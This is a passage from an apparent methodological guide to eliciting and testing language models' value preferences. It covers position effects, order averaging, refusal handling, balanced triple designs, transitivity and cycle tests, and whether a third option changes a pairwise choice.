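Each pair has two orders and each triple has six. Three rotations of a triple (ABC, BCA and CAB) would put every option in every place once, with half as many prompts. But A comes before B in two of those three, so the rotations don't balance which option in each pair the model reads first. Using all six orders balances both. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) used all six for sets of three job candidates and found that choice probabilities differed markedly between orders in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

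### How position effects behave

Position matters most when the two options are about equally good. Buchanan and Foster gave seven open-weight models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model favoured the same slot both times. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios had equal estimated utility, with individual models ranging from 27% to 59% in the equal-utility comparisons.

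Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as a model's way of expressing indifference. As evidence, they report that averaging over both orders, which turns these answers into ties, helped their utility models predict comparisons they had not been fitted to. But the colour results at temperature 1 suggest that when position decides an answer, the model's preference is smaller than the position effect, but not necessarily zero.

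Triples also allow position effects that can't occur in pairs. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour in one of Yin and colleagues' triples, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 83% of the time in another. Llama 3 8B never chose the middle colour in one triple, splitting its choices between the first and last. In pairs, all three models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. These are old, small models, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to current ones, but the forty straight answers of "B" from Claude Opus 4.8 show that strong position effects still occur.

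Longer lists may make a model's answers more sensitive to the order of the options. Song and colleagues shuffled the options in legal exam questions and counted how many questions received more than one answer over eight presentations. They tested two versions of Jev, a model that returns probabilities over a supplied list of candidates. Jev's answer changed on about 21% of questions with four options and 68–74% of questions with 32. Six ordinary language models also changed their answers more often with 32 options than with four. However, the longer lists came with different questions, and Jev's rate did not rise steadily between four and ten options. The study included no lists of two or three options, so it doesn't show how much a third option adds to the effect.

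*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that as lists grew longer, models increasingly chose options near the start, even when the numbering ran backwards. This suggests that in those tasks the models favored these options because of their position rather than their label.

Counting how often a model answers A or B overall can miss a position effect. Suppose it always answers A when comparing honesty with loyalty, in either order, and always answers B when comparing safety with fairness. The totals are even, yet position decided every answer. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows that, with balanced orders, the unevenness of the totals equals the share of questions whose chosen option changes with the order, multiplied by how unevenly the letters are used in those questions. A report should give the share of changed choices separately for pairs and triples.

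### What averaging over orders leaves uncorrected

Averaging over all presentation orders prevents any option from benefiting from its position, but the answers the model chose because of position remain in the data. These answers are spread evenly over the options, so they pull every choice probability toward an even split.

*AI-AI Bias* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a model chooses between two texts, one by a person and one by a language model. In 80% of cases, the model picks whichever text comes first, regardless of content. In the other 20%, it picks the machine-written text nine times out of ten. If both orders are used equally often, the machine-written text wins only 58% of the time.

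More generally, let position decide a fraction q of the answers, and let p be the option's choice probability in the rest. The averaged choice probability is

- q/2 + (1 − q)p in a pair
- q/3 + (1 − q)p in a triple.

Chawla and colleagues use the same formula for pairs to describe a model that sometimes answers at random.

The difference between q/2 and q/3 can look like a context effect. In the table below, honesty is four times as strong as loyalty, and answers based on content follow the Luce model exactly. Safety is as strong as loyalty in the second row and five times as strong as loyalty in the last two rows.

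| Choice set | Decided by position | Honesty | Loyalty | Observed odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, loyalty | 30% | 71% | 29% | 2.4 to 1 |
| Honesty, loyalty, weak safety | 30% | 57% | 22% | 2.6 to 1 |
| Honesty, loyalty, strong safety | 30% | 38% | 17% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Honesty, loyalty, strong safety | 50% | 37% | 22% | 1.7 to 1 |

The true odds are 4 to 1 in every row. For the same q, the triple shrinks these odds less than the pair does if honesty and loyalty together receive more than two-thirds of the content-based answers, and more if they receive less than two-thirds. In the last row, position also decides more answers in triples than in pairs.

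Position may instead work as a bonus that raises the logit of whichever option is in the favoured place. The researcher can then remove it exactly by averaging log-odds instead of probabilities. Suppose that without the bonus honesty would beat loyalty 80% of the time, which is log-odds of 1.39, and that coming first adds 2 to an option's logit. Honesty then wins 97% of the time when it comes first and 35% when it comes second. The two probabilities average 66%, but the two log-odds, 3.39 and −0.61, average 1.39, which recovers the original 80%. Buchanan and Foster correct their pairs this way. They also average log-odds over the six orders of a triple when they train a model to hold a chosen risk preference.

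Averaging log-odds recovers only part of the preference if position overrides content. In the honesty and loyalty example, if the model picks the first option regardless of content 30% of the time, averaging gives odds of 2.8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Averaging also fails when the model always picks the same option in a given order, because the log-odds are then infinite. Adding half an answer to each count is a common fix, but it can't recover a preference from a model that answers B every time.

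A few comparisons with an obvious winner, such as honesty against cruelty, help show whether position gives an option a modest bonus or overrides its content. With a modest bonus, honesty will win nearly every time in both orders. If position overrides content, cruelty will still win a steady share of the answers when it is listed in the favoured position.

With both pairs and triples, averaging over all presentation orders preserves the ranking of the options within a choice set, provided the position effect doesn't depend on which option is in the favoured position. The position effect still shrinks the margins. If position decides 30% of answers, a 60–40 preference becomes 57–43, which takes about twice as many answers to detect.

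### Repeating the questions

Asking a question once in each order can't separate a position effect from ordinary randomness, so Song and colleagues compared eight shuffled presentations of each question with eight identical ones. GLM-5.3-Flash gave the same answer to all eight identical requests on only 42% of questions. Compared with identical repetition, shuffling raised the share of questions with a changed answer by 2 to 7 percentage points for the six ordinary language models and by about 26 points for Jev. Without the identical requests, much of the language models' randomness would have looked like sensitivity to order.

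Buchanan and Foster used between 20 and 50 repeats per question for most of the models whose logits they couldn't read. The right number depends on the margin the researcher wants to detect, but equal repeats per prompt do not give pairs and triples equal precision. With 20 repeats, a pair shown in both orders gets 40 answers and a triple shown in all six orders gets 120. If the three options are about equally popular, any two of them share roughly 80 of those 120 answers. To match that precision, each pairwise prompt needs 40 repeats.

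A second round can focus on the close comparisons, since repeating a question adds little information when the model nearly always gives the same answer. Buchanan and Foster recommend this two-stage approach when the aim is efficiency rather than comparison across models. In a matched experiment, the researcher should repeat the close pairs and the triples that contain them. The margins should be estimated from the second round alone, because pairs chosen for looking close in the first round will tend to be less close than that round's data suggest.

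### Refusals and unreadable answers

Researchers must choose a rule for handling missing answers before they collect data, because different rules can produce different orderings. Suppose a model chooses honesty 45 times and loyalty 25 times, and refuses 30 times. Dropping the refusals gives honesty a 64% share, while counting each refusal as half a win for each value gives it 60%. If the model would have chosen loyalty every time it refused, honesty's share would be 45%, and loyalty would lead.

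Refusals are unlikely to be random. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) found that Claude refused to choose between two job candidates with identical characteristics listed in different orders. Dropping refusals therefore tends to remove the questions on which the model has the least reason to prefer one option, which makes the remaining preferences look more decisive. Splitting each refusal equally among the options pulls their shares toward one-half in pairs and one-third in triples, which makes preferences look less decisive.

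Dropping missing answers is a reasonable main rule, used by Chawla and colleagues and in the Center for AI Safety's values dashboard, but it is safe only if few answers are missing and the rate is similar in both formats. Buchanan and Foster report the share of valid answers separately, which reveals problems that the choice probabilities don't show. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, put about a quarter of its probability on replies other than the permitted labels. A matched study should report the share of valid answers for every choice set, along with the results in the two extreme cases where all the missing answers go to one option or the other.

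Researchers should count refusals and formatting errors separately. They can reasonably repeat a question after a garbled reply, as long as the retry limit is the same for pairs and triples. Repeating a question after a refusal is riskier, because the model is asked again until it chooses an option.

### Running both formats together

The researcher should run all the pairs and triples in one random order, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. If the researcher runs the pairs one week and the triples the next, a change to the model in between will look like an effect of the third option.

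A company can change a hosted model's weights, system behaviour or default settings, which is partly why Chawla and colleagues used open-weight models. With a hosted model, the researcher should request a dated version and record the identifier with every answer. Buchanan and Foster did this for the OpenAI models, but they list one Google model under an identifier ending in "latest", which can point to a different model later.

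### How many triples nine values need

Nine values make 36 pairs, so asking about each in both orders takes 72 prompts. They also make 84 triples, which need 504 prompts in all six orders. A smaller set of 12 triples can include every pair exactly once, at a cost of 72 prompts. To build one, number the values and place them in a grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

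The three rows and three columns give six triples. The other six are the diagonals, wrapping around to the opposite edge where necessary: 1-5-9, 2-6-7, 3-4-8, 1-6-8, 2-4-9 and 3-5-7. Each value appears in four triples, once with each of the other values.

Market researchers call this a balanced incomplete block design. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025), which used best–worst questions to rank memes, cites a guideline that each option should appear in about three to five sets. For nine values in triples, that means 9 to 15 sets, so 12 fits the guideline. But the guideline is meant for getting a reliable overall ranking, not for testing whether a third option changes the choice between two others.

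| Design | Choice sets | Prompts, asked once each | Third options that each pair meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36 | 72 | None |
| One balanced set of triples | 12 | 72 | 1 |
| Two balanced sets with no shared triples | 24 | 144 | 2 |
| All triples | 84 | 504 | 7 |

The balanced design takes 1,440 triple-wise and 2,880 pairwise answers, with 20 repeats of each triple and 40 of each pair. Asking about all the triples raises the number of triple-wise answers to 10,080.

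One balanced set is enough for a first comparison of the two overall orderings, but not to explain why they differ. If honesty and loyalty appear together only with safety, a change in their odds might be specific to safety or might happen with any third option. The ordering may also depend on which triples are in the set, because a value loses fewer triples to its two strongest rivals if it appears with both in one triple than if it appears with them separately. A researcher can check for both problems with a second balanced set. The 84 triples divide into seven balanced sets that share no triples, so the researcher can add as many sets as the budget allows.

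Any claim about third options in general requires all 84 triples. If only one pair is in doubt, the researcher can run just the seven triples that contain it, which takes 42 prompts.

A set of triples that covers every pair exactly once exists only for certain list lengths, such as 7, 9, 13 and 15. For ten values, the nearest equivalent has 30 triples, covers every pair twice and requires 180 prompts.

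### What each answer format reveals

Best-only triples suit the main comparison, since they set the same task as pairs. How much more information the other two formats provide is easiest to see when three options are equally strong and follow the Luce model. Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an answer narrows an estimate, then gives these values:

| Format | Possible answers | Information, in pairwise answers |
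|---|---|---|
| Pair | 2 | 1 |
| Triple, best-only | 3 | 1⅓ |
| Triple, best–worst or full ranking | 6 | 2⅓ |

A best-only answer gives more information than one pairwise answer because it compares the winner with both of the other options, but less than two pairwise answers because those comparisons depend on each other. The figure for rankings assumes that the model picks the best option first and then chooses between the remaining two by the same rule. Under these assumptions, a balanced set of 72 prompts provides as much information about the overall ordering as 96 pairwise answers if the model picks only the best option, or 168 if it ranks all three.

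*Best–worst scaling*, also called MaxDiff, turns such answers into scores. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) describes an option's score as the percentage of times it was chosen as best minus the percentage of times it was chosen as worst. A value chosen as best in half of its triples and as worst in a fifth scores 0.3.

*Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025) notes that a best–worst answer also implies that the utility gap between best and worst is larger than any other gap in the set. In a triple, this follows from the ranking itself, so it takes repeated answers to tell whether the middle option is closer to the best or the worst.

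Asking for more than the best option gives extra information, but it may also produce more unusable answers, because a model can name the same option as best and worst or leave an option out of a ranking. A researcher who wants both formats can ask best-only and best–worst versions of the same triples and compare the options chosen as best. If those differ, the added task has changed the answers, and the best–worst results can't be used to measure the effect of adding a third option.

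## Testing pairwise choices for cycles

In a matched experiment, the researcher needs to check the pairwise choices for cycles before comparing them with the triples. If the pairwise choices among three values form a cycle, they give no order to compare with the triple. Noisy answers produce some cycles by chance even when the underlying preferences follow a perfect ranking, so the researcher has to count the cycles and estimate how many chance alone would produce.

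### Counting circular triads

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the standard count in 1940. They called a cycle among three options a *circular triad*. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. In a cycle, each option wins once, so no option does. An option with s wins in total comes top in s(s − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of options it beats. Adding these up over all n options gives the number of triples without a cycle, and the rest are circular:

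circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

Here is an example with five values:

| Value | Beats | Wins (s) | s(s − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Safety, loyalty, fairness, kindness | 4 | 6 |
| Safety | Loyalty, fairness | 2 | 1 |
| Loyalty | Fairness, kindness | 2 | 1 |
| Fairness | Kindness | 1 | 0 |
| Kindness | Safety | 1 | 0 |

Five options make ten triples. The last column adds up to 8, so the other two triples are circular. One is safety, loyalty and kindness, and the other is safety, fairness and kindness. Both depend on kindness beating safety. If that result were reversed, there would be no cycles, so the number of cycles can overstate the number of odd comparisons.

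The *coefficient of consistence*, written ζ, compares the count with the largest number of cycles possible:

ζ = 1 − (circular triads) / (maximum possible)

The maximum is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. For five options it is 5, so the coefficient here is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A value of 1 means no cycles, and 0 means as many as possible.

A coefficient of 0.6 is close to what coin flips would produce. Three coin flips have eight possible outcomes, two of which form a cycle, so random choices produce cycles in a quarter of triples on average. With five options, that means an average of 2.5 cycles, which gives a coefficient of 0.5. Random choices score 0.6 or more 47% of the time and produce no cycles 12% of the time.

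Longer lists give a much stronger test. Nine values make 84 triples, and a random chooser would make about 21 of them circular, which gives a coefficient of 0.3. It would avoid cycles entirely only about once in 190,000 attempts. The coefficient expected by chance depends on the number of options, so coefficients from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable. The share of circular triples is easier to interpret because the share expected by chance is always 25%.

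The formula needs a result for every pair. If some pairs are missing at random, the researcher can instead count cycles among the triples whose three pairs all have results. This can leave few triples to count, since only about 6% are complete when 40% of pairs have results.

### Cycles that come from near-ties

Transitivity is a rule about preferences, but an experiment measures how often a language model picks each option. *Weak stochastic transitivity* restates the rule for choice probabilities. If the probabilities of picking A over B and B over C are both at least one half, the probability of picking A over C must be too. A model that follows this rule can still produce cycles by chance in a small sample.

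Suppose a language model's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it chooses A over B 55% of the time and B over C 55% of the time. It then chooses A over C about 60% of the time, so the true order is A, B, C. The next table shows how often the recorded majorities would still form a cycle if a coin flip breaks ties.

| Answers per pair | Chance of an apparent cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 40 | 12% |
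| 400 | Less than 0.1% |

Such cycles do little harm, because the language model has almost no preference among the three options, so any order of them describes its choices almost equally well. If the options differ slightly, collecting more answers removes the cycles. If all three are exactly tied, a quarter of triples still show apparent cycles, however many answers the researcher collects.

A test for cycles needs a *noise model*, which describes how answers would vary if there were a single consistent ranking. The simplest procedure is to fit a Bradley–Terry model to the pairwise choices, use it to simulate as many answers to each pair as were collected, and count the cycles in the simulated answers. Repeating the simulation many times shows how many cycles to expect from noise. The observed cycles are evidence against a single ranking only if they exceed that number.

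Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, ran this comparison on film preferences. They asked eight language models to choose between pairs from a list of 200 films, with 20,000 comparisons per model at temperature zero. Cycles made up 3.8–12.7% of the triples, depending on the model, while simulations from the fitted Bradley–Terry models produced 16.1–19.9%. The simulations used the same pairs and the same number of comparisons for each pair. This matters because the researchers deliberately asked more often about closely matched films.

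The language models produced fewer cycles than the Bradley–Terry model predicted. This means that Bradley–Terry described the noise badly, but it doesn't suggest hidden inconsistency. One likely reason for the poor fit is that Bradley–Terry treats each answer as a fresh random draw, while the language models gave the majority answer at least 96% of the time on average when the researchers repeated a question.

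To confirm a particular cycle, the researcher should ask its three pairs again and use only the new answers. The option that won each pair should again win significantly more than half the time. If there is no true cycle, at least one of those options has a true win rate of one half or less, so testing each pair at the 5% level keeps the risk of confirming a false cycle to at most 5%. Each option needs at least 26 wins out of 40 independent answers, or 113 out of 200.

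### A stricter rule about margins

*Strong stochastic transitivity* also restricts how large the win rates must be. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A must beat C at a rate no lower than the higher of those two. For example, if honesty beats safety 70% of the time and safety beats loyalty 60% of the time, honesty must beat loyalty at least 70% of the time. A rate of 55% would satisfy only the weak rule.

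The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the strong rule, as does any model with independent noise of the same kind for every option, so violations are evidence against those models. In every language model they tested, Chawla and colleagues found more violations than any of those models could explain, which they attribute to a single language model having several rankings. But a violation doesn't imply a cycle. In the earlier Thurstone example with unequal spreads, A beat B 64% of the time and C only 54% of the time, which breaks the strong rule even though the pairwise order is clear.

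The strong rule is also easier to break by chance. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 69% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the first two rates. With 40 answers per pair, the recorded rates will break the rule more than a quarter of the time, so a test of the strong rule needs a noise model as much as a test for cycles does.

Some violations are also reasonable. For example, a language model might be evenly split between mild happiness for a person and saving an animal's life. It might pick great happiness over mild happiness 99% of the time, but over saving the animal only 65% of the time. The strong rule requires that second figure to be at least 99%. These choices break the rule only because two versions of the same outcome are easier to compare than two different outcomes.

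### Gambles and moral violations

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of five gambles from earlier experiments on people. In one set, the chance of winning rose as the prize fell, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. They wrote the amounts and probabilities in six formats and collected 20 answers per pair in each format, ten for each order of the two gambles.

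They tested two rules. One was weak stochastic transitivity. The other was whether a mixture of rankings could produce the choice probabilities, which for three options requires

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1

For example, if A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. For each rule, they calculated a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well the rule predicts the answers with how well an unrestricted model does. They counted a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against the rule and a value between 0.316 and 3.16 as inconclusive.

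Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence of a violation, ten against the mixture rule and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from versions tuned for chat or instructions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The question's format also mattered, since six of the 11 occurred when it used percentages and a dollar sign.

The low count suggests that cycles are rare, but a model can pass the test without preferring any gamble to another. If a model always picks the gamble listed first, its choices split evenly on every pair once the researcher combines both orders, and even splits satisfy both rules. Even splits would also favour the mixture rule over the weak rule, because they lie well inside the range that the mixture rule allows but on the boundary of the weak rule's range. The untuned models' results also favoured the mixture rule over the weak rule.

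A later study by some of the same researchers found much less consistency when the options were moral violations. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) described breaches of seven principles, including physical care, loyalty, fairness and sanctity, and asked five models which of two breaches was morally worse. They wrote six sets of descriptions, ranging from severe to mild, and asked about every pair in both orders. They read the choice probabilities from the first token instead of sampling answers, so their results contain no sampling error. This gave 60 sets of pairwise results, one for each combination of model, description set and order.

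Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets, far more than chance would produce, since random majorities among seven options would avoid cycles only 0.24% of the time. Only eight sets had a ranking that the model followed at least 90% of the time on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. The mixture rule held in 13 sets. A set failed the transitivity test if any of its 35 triples formed a cycle, and the study counted even a 50.1% choice probability as a preference, so some failures may come from near-ties.

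Reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking or the set of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least bad when the descriptions were swapped. Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each pair over all six sets and both orders, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture rule, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

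The study calls this an aggregation artifact, but it combines two kinds of averaging. Averaging over both presentation orders is standard, while averaging over different descriptions can create a ranking that the model never follows for any particular set of descriptions. A researcher can separate the two by averaging over presentation order first, testing each set of descriptions for cycles, and then combining the sets.

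### Does a longer list reduce inconsistency?

Pokharel and colleagues asked three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients to treat first. The records covered 325 single adults, 698 families, 561 young people and 500 patients. Each model compared a random 40% of the pairs in each group. The coefficient of consistence ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 across models and groups, so roughly 2–5% of triples were circular.

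The study argues that the rate should have been much lower if the models' choices followed a Bradley–Terry model. It considers a list in which each option is stronger than the next by the same fixed amount in log-odds. A cycle requires at least one upset, where the weaker option wins, and upsets become exponentially rarer as the gap between two options grows. Nearly all cycles therefore involve three options close together in the list. Three consecutive options form a cycle 22% of the time if the stronger of two neighbours wins 60% of the time, but only 2% of the time if it wins 90% of the time.

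Doubling the length of the list roughly doubles the number of close triples but multiplies the total number of triples by eight. The share of triples that are circular should therefore fall to about a quarter of its previous value, and the coefficient should approach 1.

In the data, the share stayed roughly constant as the number of households or patients grew. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models' noise doesn't depend on the gap between options in the way the Bradley–Terry model requires.

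That conclusion doesn't follow from their test. They varied the list's length by taking random subsets of the households or patients they had already compared. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the full list, so its expected chance of being circular is the same for every subset size, whatever kind of noise the model has. The predicted fall applies when a longer list covers a wider range of strengths, with the same gap between neighbours. Adding households between the most and least vulnerable makes the gaps smaller, so a proper test would extend the list at its ends.

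Adding cruelty to a list of admirable values lowers the share of cycles because it creates many easy comparisons, while adding three more admirable values may raise it. The share therefore depends as much on which options are on the list as on the language model.

The study also recommends comparing every pair in a small subset, such as 30 options, before running a full experiment. It advises that collecting more comparisons will not help if the coefficient is low, which is true of new pairs, but repeating the same pairs can help a great deal. In the example with 55% margins, going from one answer per pair to 400 almost eliminated the apparent cycles. Since Pokharel and colleagues usually had only one answer per pair, their cycle rates reflect both stable inconsistencies and near-ties.

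### Better and worse versions of one outcome

A list of unrelated outcomes has no correct order, so it is hard to know which choice in a cycle is wrong. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) makes some of the order obvious by adding three worse and three better versions of each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues, who had found models' choices largely transitive. A summary of the study, MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, gives the example of a person being happy for ten minutes. The worst version is a faint flicker of contentment, and the best is happiness more intense than any the person has felt.

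The study calls each set of seven versions a ladder. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people checked and revised them. The study then kept only the ladders whose intended order GPT-5.5 could recover in several tests, which left 100 of the 146.

When the researchers showed models two versions from the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers then had the models compare every version with 30 outside options, such as saving one alligator from death, 20 times each at temperature zero. If a model prefers greater happiness to mild happiness, it should choose greater happiness over saving the alligator at least as often as it chooses mild happiness over saving it. Each pairing of a ladder with an outside option produced seven choice probabilities, and the researchers checked whether the probability ever fell from one version to the next better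 one.

On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these sequences never fell. The highest share was 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning, and the lowest was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 without instruction tuning. Reasoning raised the share for all three sizes of GPT-5.4. The smallest gained the most, rising from 25.3% to 58.2%. Reasoning lowered the share for the instruction-tuned version of GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

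A fall creates a cycle only when it crosses 50%, so that mild happiness beats the alligator, the alligator beats great happiness, and great happiness beats mild happiness. If a model chooses mild happiness over the alligator 95% of the time and great happiness over it 90% of the time, it still prefers both to the alligator, and there is no cycle. Since 40.5% of sequences have a fall, at most 40.5% can contain such a cycle when the model orders the ladder correctly.

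Noise can also cause falls. If the true rates for two neighbouring versions are 50% and 55%, 20 independent answers for each will show a fall about a third of the time. Repeated answers at temperature zero are not independent, so the exact figure doesn't apply here, but the test counts a fall of even one answer as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring versions.

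Conversely, a model can pass without responding to the ladder at all. If the alligator always wins, all seven probabilities are zero and never fall. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose average choice probabilities changed little from the worst version to the best. With reasoning, it had the highest pass rate but the lowest share of sequences with a statistically significant trend, 58%. The untuned GLM-4.5 had a significant trend in 87% of sequences but passed only 10% of the time. The pass rate therefore partly measures how decisive a model is.

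Despite these reservations, the experiment can detect a problem that an ordinary cycle count can miss. A model may order all seven versions of happiness correctly because the wording makes the order obvious. Comparing each version with the alligator tests whether the differences between versions still affect the model's choices when the other option is unrelated.

### Which inconsistencies affect the ranking

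Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that standard consistency measures give too much weight to close pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing an answer changes its log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits that answer, by the log-odds gap between the two options. This gap is 0.04 for a pair that splits 51–49 and 2.94 for one that splits 95–5. A reversal in the second pair is therefore much stronger evidence of a mistake, and repeated mistakes of that kind can move an option a long way in the ranking.

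The study tested six small models on 200 school texts that people had rated for ease of understanding and 200 student essays that people had rated for quality. The models compared each pair in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini gave the same answer in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter.

Gemma 3 4B kept its answer on 22% of all school-text pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano, but their rankings agreed with the human ranking about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across the 12 combinations of model and collection, consistency on the furthest pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. Consistency on all pairs had a correlation of 0.56 with ranking accuracy, which was not statistically significant with so few combinations.

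Strict cycles, with no ties, made up 0.0% of triples for every model. Nearly all the inconsistencies involved ties, usually with A tied with B, B tied with C, but A beating C. This pattern can be sensible, since two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) also traced most inconsistencies in models' judgements of chatbot answers to ties.

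Brocai and Becker found no strict cycles partly because of how they defined a win. If the model's answer changed when the two options were swapped, they counted the pair as a tie, so a strict cycle required the same answer in both orders for all three pairs. This rule filtered out most cycles caused by position or near-ties, so a researcher who forces every pair to have a winner will record more cycles.

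Their argument is about recovering a whole ranking, where errors on close pairs tend to cancel out. It is less reassuring when comparing pairs with triples, because the two procedures are most likely to disagree about close options. If loyalty and fairness are nearly tied, their order hardly affects the ranking of nine values, but it may be the only difference between the two orderings. There is also no human ranking that shows which values are far apart, so the researcher has to estimate the gaps from the model's own answers, preferably using half of the answers to sort pairs into close and distant and the other half to measure consistency.

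### Why the findings are compatible

The studies used different definitions of failure, which accounts for much of the difference between their results.

| Options | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Substantial evidence against a transitivity rule | 11 of 600 tests |
| School texts and essays | A strict cycle, after counting changed answers as ties | 0.0% of triples |
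| Households and patients | A cycle among single answers | About 2–5% of triples |
| Films | A cycle among majority choices | 3.8–12.7% of triples |
| Moral violations | At least one cycle in any of 35 triples | 24 of 60 sets |
| Versions of one outcome | Any fall in seven choice probabilities | 40.5% of sequences |

A low rate of cycles per triple can produce a high rate per set, so the same language model could produce both the reassuring results in the first four rows and the worrying ones in the last two. If each triple independently had a 1.5% chance of being circular, about 41% of sets with seven options would contain at least one cycle, which is close to the 40% of moral sets that failed. Cycles tend to come in groups, as in the example with five values, so the true rate per triple in the moral study may be higher than 1.5%.

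The moral study also tested each order of the options separately, so its failures include some that a study of gambles or essays would have removed by averaging across orders.

The ladder results show that models can be highly consistent when two options differ in one obvious respect, but much less so when they have to weigh unlike things against each other. Most questions about values require this kind of weighing. The 97.3% accuracy within ladders is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will order honesty, loyalty and safety. The 59.5% figure is more relevant, though the strictness of that measure exaggerates the inconsistency.

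A study of nine values can usefully report how many of the 84 triples are circular, how many would be expected from noise, and which cycles reappear in new answers. A few cycles among near-ties don't prevent a ranking, but a confirmed cycle with wide margins is an obstacle because every possible order contradicts at least one clear preference.

### What remains untested when there are no cycles

Finding no cycles doesn't show that a language model is choosing by its values. A model that always picked the alphabetically first option would never produce a cycle. Rewording the options would expose that rule, since replacing "honesty" with "candour" would change that option's place in the ordering.

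We can also infer very little about choices among three options from the absence of cycles in pairwise choices. The earlier mixture of rankings that fitted a Bradley–Terry model perfectly had no pairwise cycles, yet its pairwise favourite no longer led when all three options were offered together.

Buchanan and Foster test the two questions separately, using investment choices. Their transitivity test uses only pairs, and they score a triple only if the first two comparisons show that the model prefers A to B and B to C. In a separate test, they add a third investment that is worse than both A and B and check whether the odds of choosing A over B stay the same. A model can pass the first test on every triple and still fail the second, because only the second shows it three options at once.

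## Testing whether a third option changes the choice between two

Suppose a language model picks honesty over loyalty in 60 of 100 answers. A researcher then adds safety as a third option and collects 100 new answers. The model picks honesty 35 times, loyalty 45 times and safety 20 times, so honesty now trails loyalty. How strongly this reversal counts against a single ranking depends on which feature of the answers the researcher tests.

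### Three tests on the same answers

The most sensitive test compares log-odds. In the pair, honesty's log-odds against loyalty are ln(60/40) = 0.41. In the triple, leaving out the answers that went to safety, they are ln(35/45) = −0.25. The shift is −0.66, which means that honesty's odds against loyalty have roughly halved. If every answer is an independent draw, the standard error of the shift comes from the four counts:

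√(1/60 + 1/40 + 1/35 + 1/45) = 0.30

Dividing the shift by its standard error gives a z-score of about −2.2. Chance alone would produce a shift at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time.

A *reversal*, in which one option leads in the pair and the other leads in the triple, is harder to confirm than a shift in the odds, because each lead has to be significant on its own. Honesty's 60–40 lead in the pair is significant, since coin flips would give honesty 60 or more answers less than 3% of the time. Loyalty's 45–35 lead in the triple is not, since coin flips would give loyalty at least 45 of those 80 answers about 16% of the time. So there is fair evidence that adding safety moved the odds towards loyalty, but not that loyalty leads in the triple.

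The third test checks for violations of regularity, the rule that adding an option never raises the share of an option already there. Loyalty's share rose from 40% to 45% with the third option added. The standard error of that difference is 7 percentage points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. With about 800 answers to each choice set, a five-point rise would be two standard errors above zero.

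A regularity breach always shifts the log-odds, because any share that loyalty gains leaves less for honesty, but it doesn't necessarily reverse their order. If honesty had fallen from 60% to 50% while loyalty rose from 40% to 45%, honesty would still be chosen more often.

### What each result rules out

| Confirmed result | Choice models it rules out | Choice models that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
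| Log-odds shift | Luce | Thurstone, elimination by aspects, other mixtures of rankings |
| Reversal | Luce, and Thurstone with equal spreads and independent draws | Thurstone with unequal spreads, elimination by aspects, other mixtures of rankings |
| Regularity breach | Every mixture of rankings, including all the models above | Models in which the third option changes how the language model assesses the other two |

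Regularity must hold if every answer follows some complete ranking. Any ranking that puts loyalty first among three values, including honesty, also puts loyalty above honesty, so the model can't choose loyalty from the three more often than it chooses it from just loyalty and honesty.

With three options, the reverse also holds: if no option gains share between any pair and the triple, some mixture of rankings fits all the results. The ranking honesty, loyalty, safety applies exactly when loyalty beats safety but doesn't come first, which gives its probability:

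P(honesty, loyalty, safety) = P(loyalty beats safety) − P(loyalty first of three)

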